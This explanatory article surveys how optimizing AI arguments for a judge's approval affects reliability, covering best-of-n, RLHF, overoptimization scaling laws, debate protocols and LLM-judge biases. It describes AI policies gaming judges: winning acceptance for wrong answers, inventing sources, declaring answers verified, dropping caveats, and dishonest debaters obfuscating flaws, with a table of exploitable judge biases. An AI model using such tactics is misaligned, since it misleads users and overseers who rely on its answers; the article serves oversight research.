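# How optimizing AI arguments for persuasiveness affects the reliability of judges

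## What does it mean to optimize an argument against a judge?

Optimizing an argument against a judge means selecting an AI model's outputs, or training the model, so that a particular judge accepts its arguments more often. The judge may be a person or another AI model. Typically, a language model answers a question and gives an argument for its answer, such as a worked solution or quotations from a source. The judge reads both and accepts or rejects the answer. Developers then use the verdicts to choose which outputs to keep or to train the model further.

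Optimizing an argument for a judge's acceptance would be harmless if the judge could check everything. Often the judge can't, because the proof is too hard to follow or the judge has only three minutes. Some wrong answers then look right, and a procedure that rewards acceptance rewards them along with the correct ones. The proportion of each depends on the judge's weaknesses.

Researchers call the model being optimized the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward). The policy's approval is the verdict or score it receives from the judge. To measure what the optimization did, researchers also need gold labels, the true answers to the questions, which they keep out of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used competition-style mathematics problems that had an answer key. They used the key to measure correctness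 but did not reward the policy for matching it. They wanted to imitate tasks that have no answer key, since a developer who had one would simply train on it.

### Where the approval comes from

The best-known training method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a reward model, a second network that predicts those preferences as a score. Finally, they optimize the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

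The judge used in training stands in for a person, whose approval in turn stands in for the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards: the correctness that developers want, the approval of people working under time limits, and an automatic score that approximates this approval during training and so inherits those people's weaknesses.

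In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human, either by labelling preferences for a reward model or by scoring outputs directly. Lower cost is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that a preference label costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI model.

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rather than a judge assigns the reward, either by comparing the final answer with a reference or by running the model's code against tests. A persuasive explanation doesn't increase the reward, so RLVR is a useful upper bound in experiments on what a model can learn from a judge's approval.

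### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes n outputs for the same question, a judge scores each one, and the procedure returns the output with the highest score. In Lambert's example, four outputs for one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the procedure returns the first.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that best-of-n treats the predicted reward as the true reward. If the output that scored 0.7 is a fluent mistake and the one that scored 0.5 is a correct but clumsy solution, best-of-n returns the mistake. Drawing more samples helps only if a correct output eventually scores higher than every wrong one.

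The number n works like a dial for the amount of pressure. The research group Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), makes this exact. Take a pool of N outputs and rank them by the judge's score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. If the procedure draws n of them with replacement and keeps the best, the output with rank r comes out with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

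The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r. The second subtracts the chance that every draw ranks below r. In a pool of 50, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected at n = 1, about 18% at n = 10 and about 33% at n = 20.

Another common measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when optimization has changed nothing and grows as the outputs move away from those of the original policy. For best-of-n it is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, a bound that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses to compare the method with reinforcement learning. The bound is about 0.6 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. As n grows, each extra sample moves the outputs less.

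The scorer need not be the judge who gives the final verdict. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), a separate preference model picked the most persuasive argument, using a prompt that told it to optimize for the judge's feedback. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024), the arguing model chose among its own drafts. "Best-of-16" selection can therefore optimize arguments against the judge more or less strongly, depending on how well the scorer predicts what the judge will find persuasive.

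### One round of reinforcement learning on approval

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. One round of RL on approval goes like this:

1. *Sample.* The policy writes several outputs for each question in a batch.
2. *Score.* The judge reads each output, and its verdict becomes the reward. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes eight times on every solution, so six favourable votes give a reward of 0.75.
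3. *Reinforce.* The training algorithm compares each reward with the average, then adjusts the weights so that above-average outputs become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Suppose four solutions to one problem earn scores of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The average is 0.5, so their advantages, or differences from the average, are +0.5, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.5. The update for each solution is proportional to A × ∇ log π, where A is the advantage and ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that makes that solution more probable. The formula does not include the gold label. If a wrong solution that declared its result "clearly verified" got the top score, the update would make that solution more probable, and quite possibly the same phrase in answers to other questions.

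The next round starts from the altered model, while the judge usually stays frozen (it isn't trained), so small shifts can accumulate. To discourage the model from drifting too far, many set-ups subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the model's KL divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert reports that developers who train reasoning models with verifiable rewards often turn this penalty off.

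Best-of-n can only select outputs that the starting model already writes occasionally, whereas RL, through repetition, can move gradually towards outputs that the starting model would almost never have produced. What a model learns from RL on one question also affects its answers to others. Arcadia Alignment warns that RL may therefore select tricks that work on the judge across all questions, which best-of-n on single questions cannot reveal. The group still uses best-of-n as a preliminary test because it takes less compute than RL, and argues that a format that fails under weak optimization is unlikely to hold up under strong optimization. The general name for the danger is judge hacking, which means gaining approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

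Some experiments use other methods to optimize for a judge's preferences. Prompt optimization revises a model's instructions without changing its weights. Khan and colleagues used it to tune their debaters' prompts for a higher win rate. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of outputs in which a judge preferred one to the other, without the separate reward model that RLHF needs (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). The training widens the gap in probability between the preferred output and the rejected one, though Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, with the rejected one falling further. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adapted DPO to debates with several turns.

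### Approval, judge accuracy and policy accuracy

When approval goes up, the policy may have become better at the task, at presenting answers that were already right, or at getting wrong answers accepted. Telling these apart takes several measurements. Approval is the share of answers that the judge accepts. Policy accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

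Here is an invented example. A policy answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, both before and after optimization.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 60) | 48 | 58 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 8 | 34 |
| Approval | 56% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 85% |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 64% |
| Policy accuracy | 60% | 60% |

Optimization raises the judge's approval rate from 56% to 92%, but the policy solves no more problems than before, and 26 of the 36 additional approvals go to wrong answers. A developer who can see only the reward would think the training had worked. The judge's approval also loses most of its value as evidence that an answer is right. Before optimization, 86% of accepted answers were right. Afterwards 63% are, barely above the 60% that a user would get by trusting every answer.

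Judge accuracy of 64% is only slightly better than the 60% a judge would score by accepting everything. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues tracked their judge's performance in 2026 with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when the verdicts carry no information about the truth. In the invented example, the coefficient drops from 0.59 to 0.21.

If the policy had instead learned to answer 90 questions correctly, and the judge had still accepted 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, approval would have reached only 74%. The developer sees only the approval rate, so the policy that learned nothing but presentation looks much better than one that learned to answer 50% more questions correctly. Real training can have a similar result. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that small models trained against frozen judges won more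 acceptance while their accuracy rose by at most four percentage points.

The most important measure depends on how the judge is used. If the answers it accepts go straight to users, the false positive rate matters most. If the judge is used only to train a model that will later work alone, policy accuracy matters more, which is why Arcadia Alignment makes it the main outcome. Comparing false positive rates takes care, because a stronger policy leaves a different and probably harder set of mistakes. Wen and colleagues therefore compute the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

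### Consultancy, debate and the proposer-critic format

The judge may hear from one model or two. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, the judge can question it, and nobody argues the other side. Researchers mostly use this format as a baseline for debate, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge, which makes consultancy the format closest to everyday chatbot use.

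Debate adds an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and a model can train by playing against itself. Khan and colleagues ran three rounds in which both debaters wrote at the same time after reading the earlier rounds. They allowed each debater 150 words per round and a lone consultant 300, so that judges read equally long transcripts in both formats.

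In the proposer-critic format, only one model offers an answer. A critic then argues about the answer's flaws, and the judge rules on the answer. Some versions give the proposer a rebuttal. In the 2026 version by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's reward is r, its share of the judge's votes, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. The critic's reward rises whenever the judge rejects the answer, whether the critic found a real error or made a sound solution look doubtful.

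### Who picks the side

In many experiments, the researcher tells the model what to argue. Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy twice, once with the consultant arguing for the correct answer and once for the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues did the same in 2024 and said it simulated the worst case for RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The design directly measures how well a model can persuade a judge of a wrong answer. But half the advice is wrong by design, and policy accuracy is meaningless because the model never chooses an answer.

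In ordinary use and in most RL training, the model picks its own answer. To study that case, Kenton and colleagues also analysed what they call open consultancy, keeping only the runs in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The consultant argued for the wrong answer in 12% to 29% of these runs, depending on the type of task, compared with 50% across all the assigned runs.

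Wrong answers that a model is assigned also differ from those it chooses. An assigned wrong answer may concern an easy question, whereas one the model chose is its own mistake. Kenton and colleagues suspect that such mistakes are more common on harder questions, where the judge is likely to struggle too. Training for honesty may also make a model argue poorly for an assigned answer it would not have given. We therefore cannot assume that a finding about assigned sides holds when the model chooses freely, or the reverse.

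### What the judge is missing

A judge may lack information or ability. Khan and colleagues created an information gap with QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters could read the story, typically about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) long, but the judge could not. A tool marked each quotation that matched the text exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup relies heavily on this tool. Without it, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not detect this.

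When there is an ability gap, the judge has all the relevant information but lacks the skill to work out the answer. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having weaker models judge a stronger model's arguments on mathematics, logic and science questions. The people in the study by Wen and colleagues were somewhere between an ability gap and an information gap, because they had the whole passage, about 5,000 tokens on average, but only three minutes to decide.

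When a debater has more information than the judge, a single verified quotation may settle the matter, and a liar cannot forge it. But the judge has to follow the reasoning when the debater's advantage is in ability, and a false step may look just like a true one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats a warning from Kenton and colleagues (2024) that experiments with verified quotes and privileged access to the text limit how fully researchers can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. Future models will presumably have more ability than their overseers as well as more information.

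### Elo ratings as a measure of persuasiveness

Researchers who compare debaters need a measure of persuasiveness, preferably one that works without gold labels. The basic quantity is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given model's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have the two debaters swap sides and take the average. They then convert win rates from many pairings into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

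1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Two debaters with equal Elo ratings are each expected to win 50% of the time. A debater who leads by 100 points is expected to win 64% of the time, and one who leads by 400 points is expected to win 91% of the time. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and they apply to a particular judge and pool of opponents.

A debater can earn a high rating whether or not the answers it defends are correct. Khan and colleagues, and later Kenton and colleagues, therefore use the gold labels to rate each debater separately for defending correct answers and for defending wrong ones. The difference between the two ratings is the model's truth advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is rated 120 on the correct side and 20 on the wrong side. When it debates a copy of itself, the correct side should win 64% of the time, which is also the judge's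 accuracy. If optimization raises both ratings by 200 points, the model becomes far more persuasive, but the judge is still right 64% of the time. Judge accuracy in such a debate improves only if the correct side's rating rises more than the wrong side's.

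## When should selection by a judge favour true arguments, and when false ones?

A judge's score depends partly on whether an argument is right and partly on other features, such as its length, fluency, confident tone or agreement with what the judge already believed. Among ordinary arguments, the better ones may well score higher. But strong selection picks the arguments with extreme scores, and an argument can get an extreme score because it happens to do well on those other features. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

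In the simplest case, the score is X + Z, where X is the quality of the output and Z is noise that has nothing to do with quality. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected quality of an output with score s is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score reflects an average of half a point of real improvement. When the noise has three times the variance of quality, each extra point reflects only a quarter of a point. Expected quality still rises with the score, so noise of this kind makes progress look larger than it is but cannot by itself make selection favour false arguments.

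Gao and colleagues list the possibilities using a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in which the case of independent noise is called "regressional" Goodhart. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs outside the range where the score was reliable. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In causal Goodhart, the rewarded feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for instance, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the score.

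### A model with two means and two spreads

The following model is only an illustration of how selection could help either side. One debater writes n honest arguments for the right answer, and another writes n false arguments for a wrong answer. The judge scores every argument for persuasiveness, and each debater submits its highest-scoring argument. The scores are normally distributed, with mean μH and spread (standard deviation) σH for honest arguments, and mean μF and spread σF for false ones.

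The best of n draws from a normal distribution has an expected score of μ + σ·m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gap between the two submitted arguments is therefore

(μH − μF) + (σH − σF)·m(n).

With no selection, honest arguments lead by the difference in means. Selection changes that lead only through the difference in spreads. Because m(n) keeps growing, though slowly, the side with the wider spread eventually leads, whatever the means.

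Suppose that honest arguments average 1 and false ones average 0. The gap then changes as follows:

| n | m(n) | σH = 0.5, σF = 1 | σH = 1, σF = 1 | σH = 1, σF = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | −0.17 | 1.00 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −0.62 | 1.00 | 2.62 |

If false arguments vary more, true arguments lose their lead a little before n = 30. A judge who always picks the higher score would be right about 81% of the time at n = 1 but only about 60% of the time at n = 16. If the spreads were swapped, so that true arguments varied more, the judge's accuracy would rise from 81% to more than 99%. If both spreads were 1, the lead would not change, but accuracy would still rise from 76% to about 91%, because the best of 16 arguments varies less than a single argument does.

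The reversal comes from the upper tails of the two score distributions. When σH = 0.5 and σF = 1, half of the honest arguments score above 1, compared with 16% of the false ones. The shares scoring above 2 are equal, at 2.3%. About one false argument in 740 scores above 3, but only one honest argument in 32,000 does. The same problem would arise without an opponent if a single policy wrote both kinds equally often, since 98% of its outputs scoring above 3 would be false.

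It is not obvious whether true or false arguments vary more in persuasiveness in practice. A liar can invent evidence and choose the most defensible of many wrong answers, while an honest debater must keep to the facts. This suggests that false arguments vary more. But the most impressive inventions fail if the judge can verify quotations, and an honest debater may occasionally find a demonstration clear enough to settle the matter.

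A debater with a weak case has a reason to gamble if only winning counts, and misleading the judge is one way to gamble. Similarly, Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind will often start a large fight, which worsens the expected score but improves the chance of winning. They suggest that the judge could instead award a graded score between −1 and 1, so that debaters have no reason to take gambles that lower their average score.

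The model assumes that scores are normally distributed, but real scores may not be. At large n, the result depends almost entirely on the shape of the far tail, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. The model also assumes that the same judge selects the arguments and gives the verdict, and that neither debater replies to the other. Finally, it keeps the two distributions fixed, whereas RL can change their means and spreads by teaching the policy new ways to argue. Experiments can detect such changes by measuring the truth advantage before and after optimization.

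### Gao and colleagues' measurements

Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements of how quality changes as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with the gold model and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 series against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

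As optimization continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The researchers fitted one curve for each method. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in gold score, they found

- for best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- for RL: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β, which both depend on the proxy, describe the initial gains and how quickly further optimization erodes them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Past that point, a user would do better with a single random sample. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

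The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6, and then tested its prediction at n = 60,000. The prediction held, although using sixty times as many samples raised the divergence only to about 10. In RL without a penalty, by contrast, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

However, the same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization in different methods. RL needed far more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain, and also to produce the same damage. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold-score curves looked much more alike, though RL's peaked somewhat higher.

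One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. By n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, though, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. At n = 30,000, the top answer for this riddle was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

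Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Larger policies started with higher gold scores and gained less, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores grew about as much as it did for smaller policies. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. The RL formula also implies that retraining the proxy k times during training would raise the gold score by an extra βd log k, if α and β stay the same in every round.

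DPO and related methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the RL formula also fitted results from these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

These results concern a learned proxy that drifts away from the judge it imitates, but the judge itself may also be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes choose outputs that only appear to match their intent. Their experiment leaves out this source of error because it defines the gold model's verdict as the truth. They also considered their models too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the score, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could do this.

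### Why truth might win under opposition

In the cases discussed so far, nobody answers the false argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) observes that developers could not have trained AlphaGo, the Go program, by maximizing human approval of each move, because some of its moves looked wrong to human experts. But a beginner can tell which move was better if two strong players continue the game to the end and count the points. Debate is meant to help judges in the same way, by having opponents answer each other's arguments.

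Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In the model above, a false argument loses its score once the opponent refutes it, however polished it is, so opposition should lower μF and remove the highest scores from the false distribution.

In their example, a person asks where to go on vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The person might never have thought about passports, but can judge the last statement. Each debater picks the line of argument it expects to be strongest instead of listing every consideration, so if that line fails, the judge can assume the others would have failed too.

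Their mathematical example shows how much work this can save. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to a huge limit, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is false, at least one half's count must be false, and Bob names that half. They repeat this until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. With a limit of 2^1000, this takes a thousand halvings. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no false half to name.

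Complexity theory generalizes the example. The judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer the questions in the class P. With one adviser who supplies a solution to check, it can answer the questions in NP. With two debaters who play optimally for polynomially many turns, it can answer everything in PSPACE, the class of questions that take only a polynomial amount of memory to answer, however long that takes. PSPACE includes the problem of playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited.

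Irving and colleagues also ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six random pixels identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its answer during the game.

The claim about lying depends on several conditions, and the paper says that whether they hold in a given setting is an empirical question. The debaters have to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. The judge has to rule correctly on the final statement, even when it contradicts a belief the judge already holds. The PSPACE result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation, so Bob can always find the false half.

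### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limits that a liar can exploit. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

They illustrate the trick with RSA-2048, a very large number of the kind used in encryption. The honest debater runs an efficient test showing that the number is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could factor the number, and encryption relies on that being infeasible. So the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same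 about the proof that the test works.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to succeed, because a judge might notice that factoring is much harder than checking the proof of a test. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked like honest ones. The dishonest debater repeatedly chose a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, then argued from it. A debater can do this without knowing where the mistakes are.

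The judge then sees a long argument that one debater says is very unlikely to contain a flaw and the other insists is flawed. Checking a few steps rarely helps, because almost every step of an obfuscated argument is correct, as every step of an honest one is. If one step in 500 is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will miss it 98% of the time. A judge who trusts such arguments will therefore accept false ones, but distrusting them means rejecting long honest arguments too. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to reach the right verdict, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

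They had no solution, and concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. If both debaters know that a conclusion is false but neither can show why, debate does not give honest arguments the advantage that Irving and colleagues hoped for.

Rewarding the winner also favours overconfidence when the truth is uncertain. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whichever debater gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano fixed this with a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the best expected score when they state the probabilities they believe, but it does not help with obfuscation.

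### What if every argument has a convincing rebuttal?

Rebuttals are also optimized to convince the judge. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on why debate might work, calls an explanation of what is wrong with a proposal a "defeater". A model trained to produce defeaters could learn to persuade a judge to reject any proposal, even a good one. The essay therefore assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own, so a debater who uses a bad one risks being exposed on the next turn.

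In one proposed debate game, a debater earns 1 point for a convincing rebuttal and loses 2 for being convincingly rebutted. A debater who concedes loses no points. Rebutting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of convincing the judge is more than twice the chance of being convincingly rebutted in turn. If judges can usually recognize the truth, honest rebuttals meet this condition and dishonest ones don't, so once both debaters are honest, neither gains by lying.

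But true arguments may have convincing rebuttals too. The scoring would then not determine whether the debaters settle on honesty or on another strategy. According to a note added to the essay after a discussion with a reader, the judge cannot distinguish honest play from dishonest play at all if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply.

The author prefers to assume that false rebuttals are harder to find during training, even if they always exist. On that assumption, how reliable the judge looks depends heavily on the amount of optimization. A weak search would find mostly honest rebuttals, and the judge would look reliable. A much stronger search might find false rebuttals to everything, much as the wider distribution overtakes the narrower one at large n.

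### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the debater write everything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computation. The protocols are "doubly efficient" because the judge also needs little computation, far less than the honest debater.

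In the basic protocol, debater A carries out a procedure and writes down every step. Debater B repeats the work and points to one step where A went wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements needed stays constant, however long the procedure is. Each debater can also question a separate copy of the other that has not seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to keep changing a false story.

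Human judgements are not always consistent, so another version of the protocol lets A state probabilities. For example, in a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn, A might exclude a study and estimate that three quarters of people would agree that it has a clear methodological flaw. If B disputes this estimate, the question goes to human raters, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The honest side is guaranteed to win at least 60% of the time under this protocol, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure.

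The guarantee holds only if small errors in the probabilities do not add up to a different conclusion. The paper expresses this with a constant K. If no individual probability changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer may change by at most Kε. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is small compared with the square root of the number of steps.

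Its other assumptions are harder to meet. A person with enough time must be able to check the complete written argument. The theorem therefore doesn't cover answers that a model reaches through pattern recognition and cannot justify in steps that a human could follow. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements must be right. The paper leaves open whether the result would still hold if people answered some of the questions wrongly. Optimizing arguments to exploit a judge's errors would steer them towards those questions.

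### Prover-estimator debate

Writing everything out gives up the main advantage of debate, which was that the debaters could examine one small part of a huge argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep that advantage by giving the opponent an easier job. The opponent only has to make reasonable estimates of where the flaw might be, rather than locate it.

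A round works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, says whether the probability that Bob, the estimator, has already given the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims that together would establish it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for whether the subclaims are true.
4. Bob's new estimates imply a probability for the claim itself. If it differs from the earlier one in the direction that Alice predicted, Alice is paid in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses by the same rule. An answer of "about right" pays nothing.
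5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that.

In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's probability with a human judgement. Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among five and doesn't know which it is, and Bob gives each a 20% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, where Bob is off by only 0.2. If she does the same thing again, Bob is off by at most 0.04 in the next round. Alice would have to know where the flaw was to earn much, but obfuscation depends on nobody knowing that.

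The main theorem turns this into a bound on Alice's payoff. For any strategy that Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob, with somewhat more computation, that holds Alice's average payoff to at most

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where d is the number of levels of subclaims, η is a small margin and ρ describes how fragile the argument is. An Alice who is honest, and who can answer every subclaim, is guaranteed at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on questions with suitable arguments. Training for a higher payoff should therefore favour correct answers, even if Alice is free to obfuscate.

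An argument is suitable for debate if it is stable. When each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. The paper's example is a majority vote over studies of a drug. If two thirds of the studies find that the drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with q essential steps, a single mistake breaks the proof, and ρ is as large as q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and using debate for less exact evidence.

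An honest prover may lose if it has only unstable arguments. The bound on a dishonest prover does not depend on stability, however, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three authors who joined later found and corrected the error, and the definition used here comes from the July 2026 revision.

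The protocol is also limited by Bob's work, which grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so Alice must use few at a time. Stability does reduce the training needed. With five subclaims and six levels, an opponent who picked subclaims at random would find a single hidden flaw about once in 15,600 debates. If ρ is 2, the new protocol needs on the order of 64 debates, ignoring constants, before the reward starts to distinguish honest from dishonest play.

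The guarantee holds on average, so the verdict in any one debate may still be wrong. It also describes equilibria, the strategies that ideal training would reach, and actual training may end up elsewhere. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists four claims that developers would need to establish: that the model has become good at the game, that good play is linked to honesty, that the model will stay honest in deployment, and that a few errors there would be tolerable. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), small language models trained on a version of prover-estimator debate settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

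## What happens to an LLM judge when a model is trained on its approval?

Training a policy on the approval of a frozen language-model judge changes the answers the judge has to assess. In several experiments from 2026, policies trained against such a judge, with no opponent to point out errors, earned very high scores without getting better at the task. Kenton and colleagues used this single-policy setup as the baseline for their debate training that year.

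Some of the exploits these policies learned are so crude that a reader would immediately see something was wrong. Others are fluent wrong answers that look like good work until someone checks the details.

### Biases that judges have before training

Researchers have listed many features that raise a language-model judge's score without improving the answer. A judge may favour an answer because of its place in a comparison, because it is longer, or because the judge's own model wrote it. These biases are among the best documented, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three in recent judges that read images as well as text. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds an authoritative tone and a fluent style to the list.

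*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that people share some of these biases, since invented references and rich formatting sway them too. But according to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), model judges penalize answers that express uncertainty, whereas people do not. Training a policy on a model's approval can therefore reward it for leaving out honest doubts.

Researchers typically test for a bias by adding a cue to an answer and checking whether the judge's preference changes. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested for authority bias by using a language model to add made-up citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and to make the correct answers worse.

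| Bias | What the judge favours | How a policy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer answers | Pad the answer |
| Confident tone | Certainty over expressed doubt | Leave out caveats |
| Authority | Citations and expert names | Invent sources |
| Formatting | Rich visual structure | Add headings and lists |
| Self-assessment | Answers that vouch for themselves | Declare the answer correct |
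| Self-preference | Text by the judge's own model | Imitate the judge's style |
| Position | One place in a comparison | Hard to exploit, since the procedure sets the order |

A judge can also mistake a defect for a strength. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a software library that contained live login credentials and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive.

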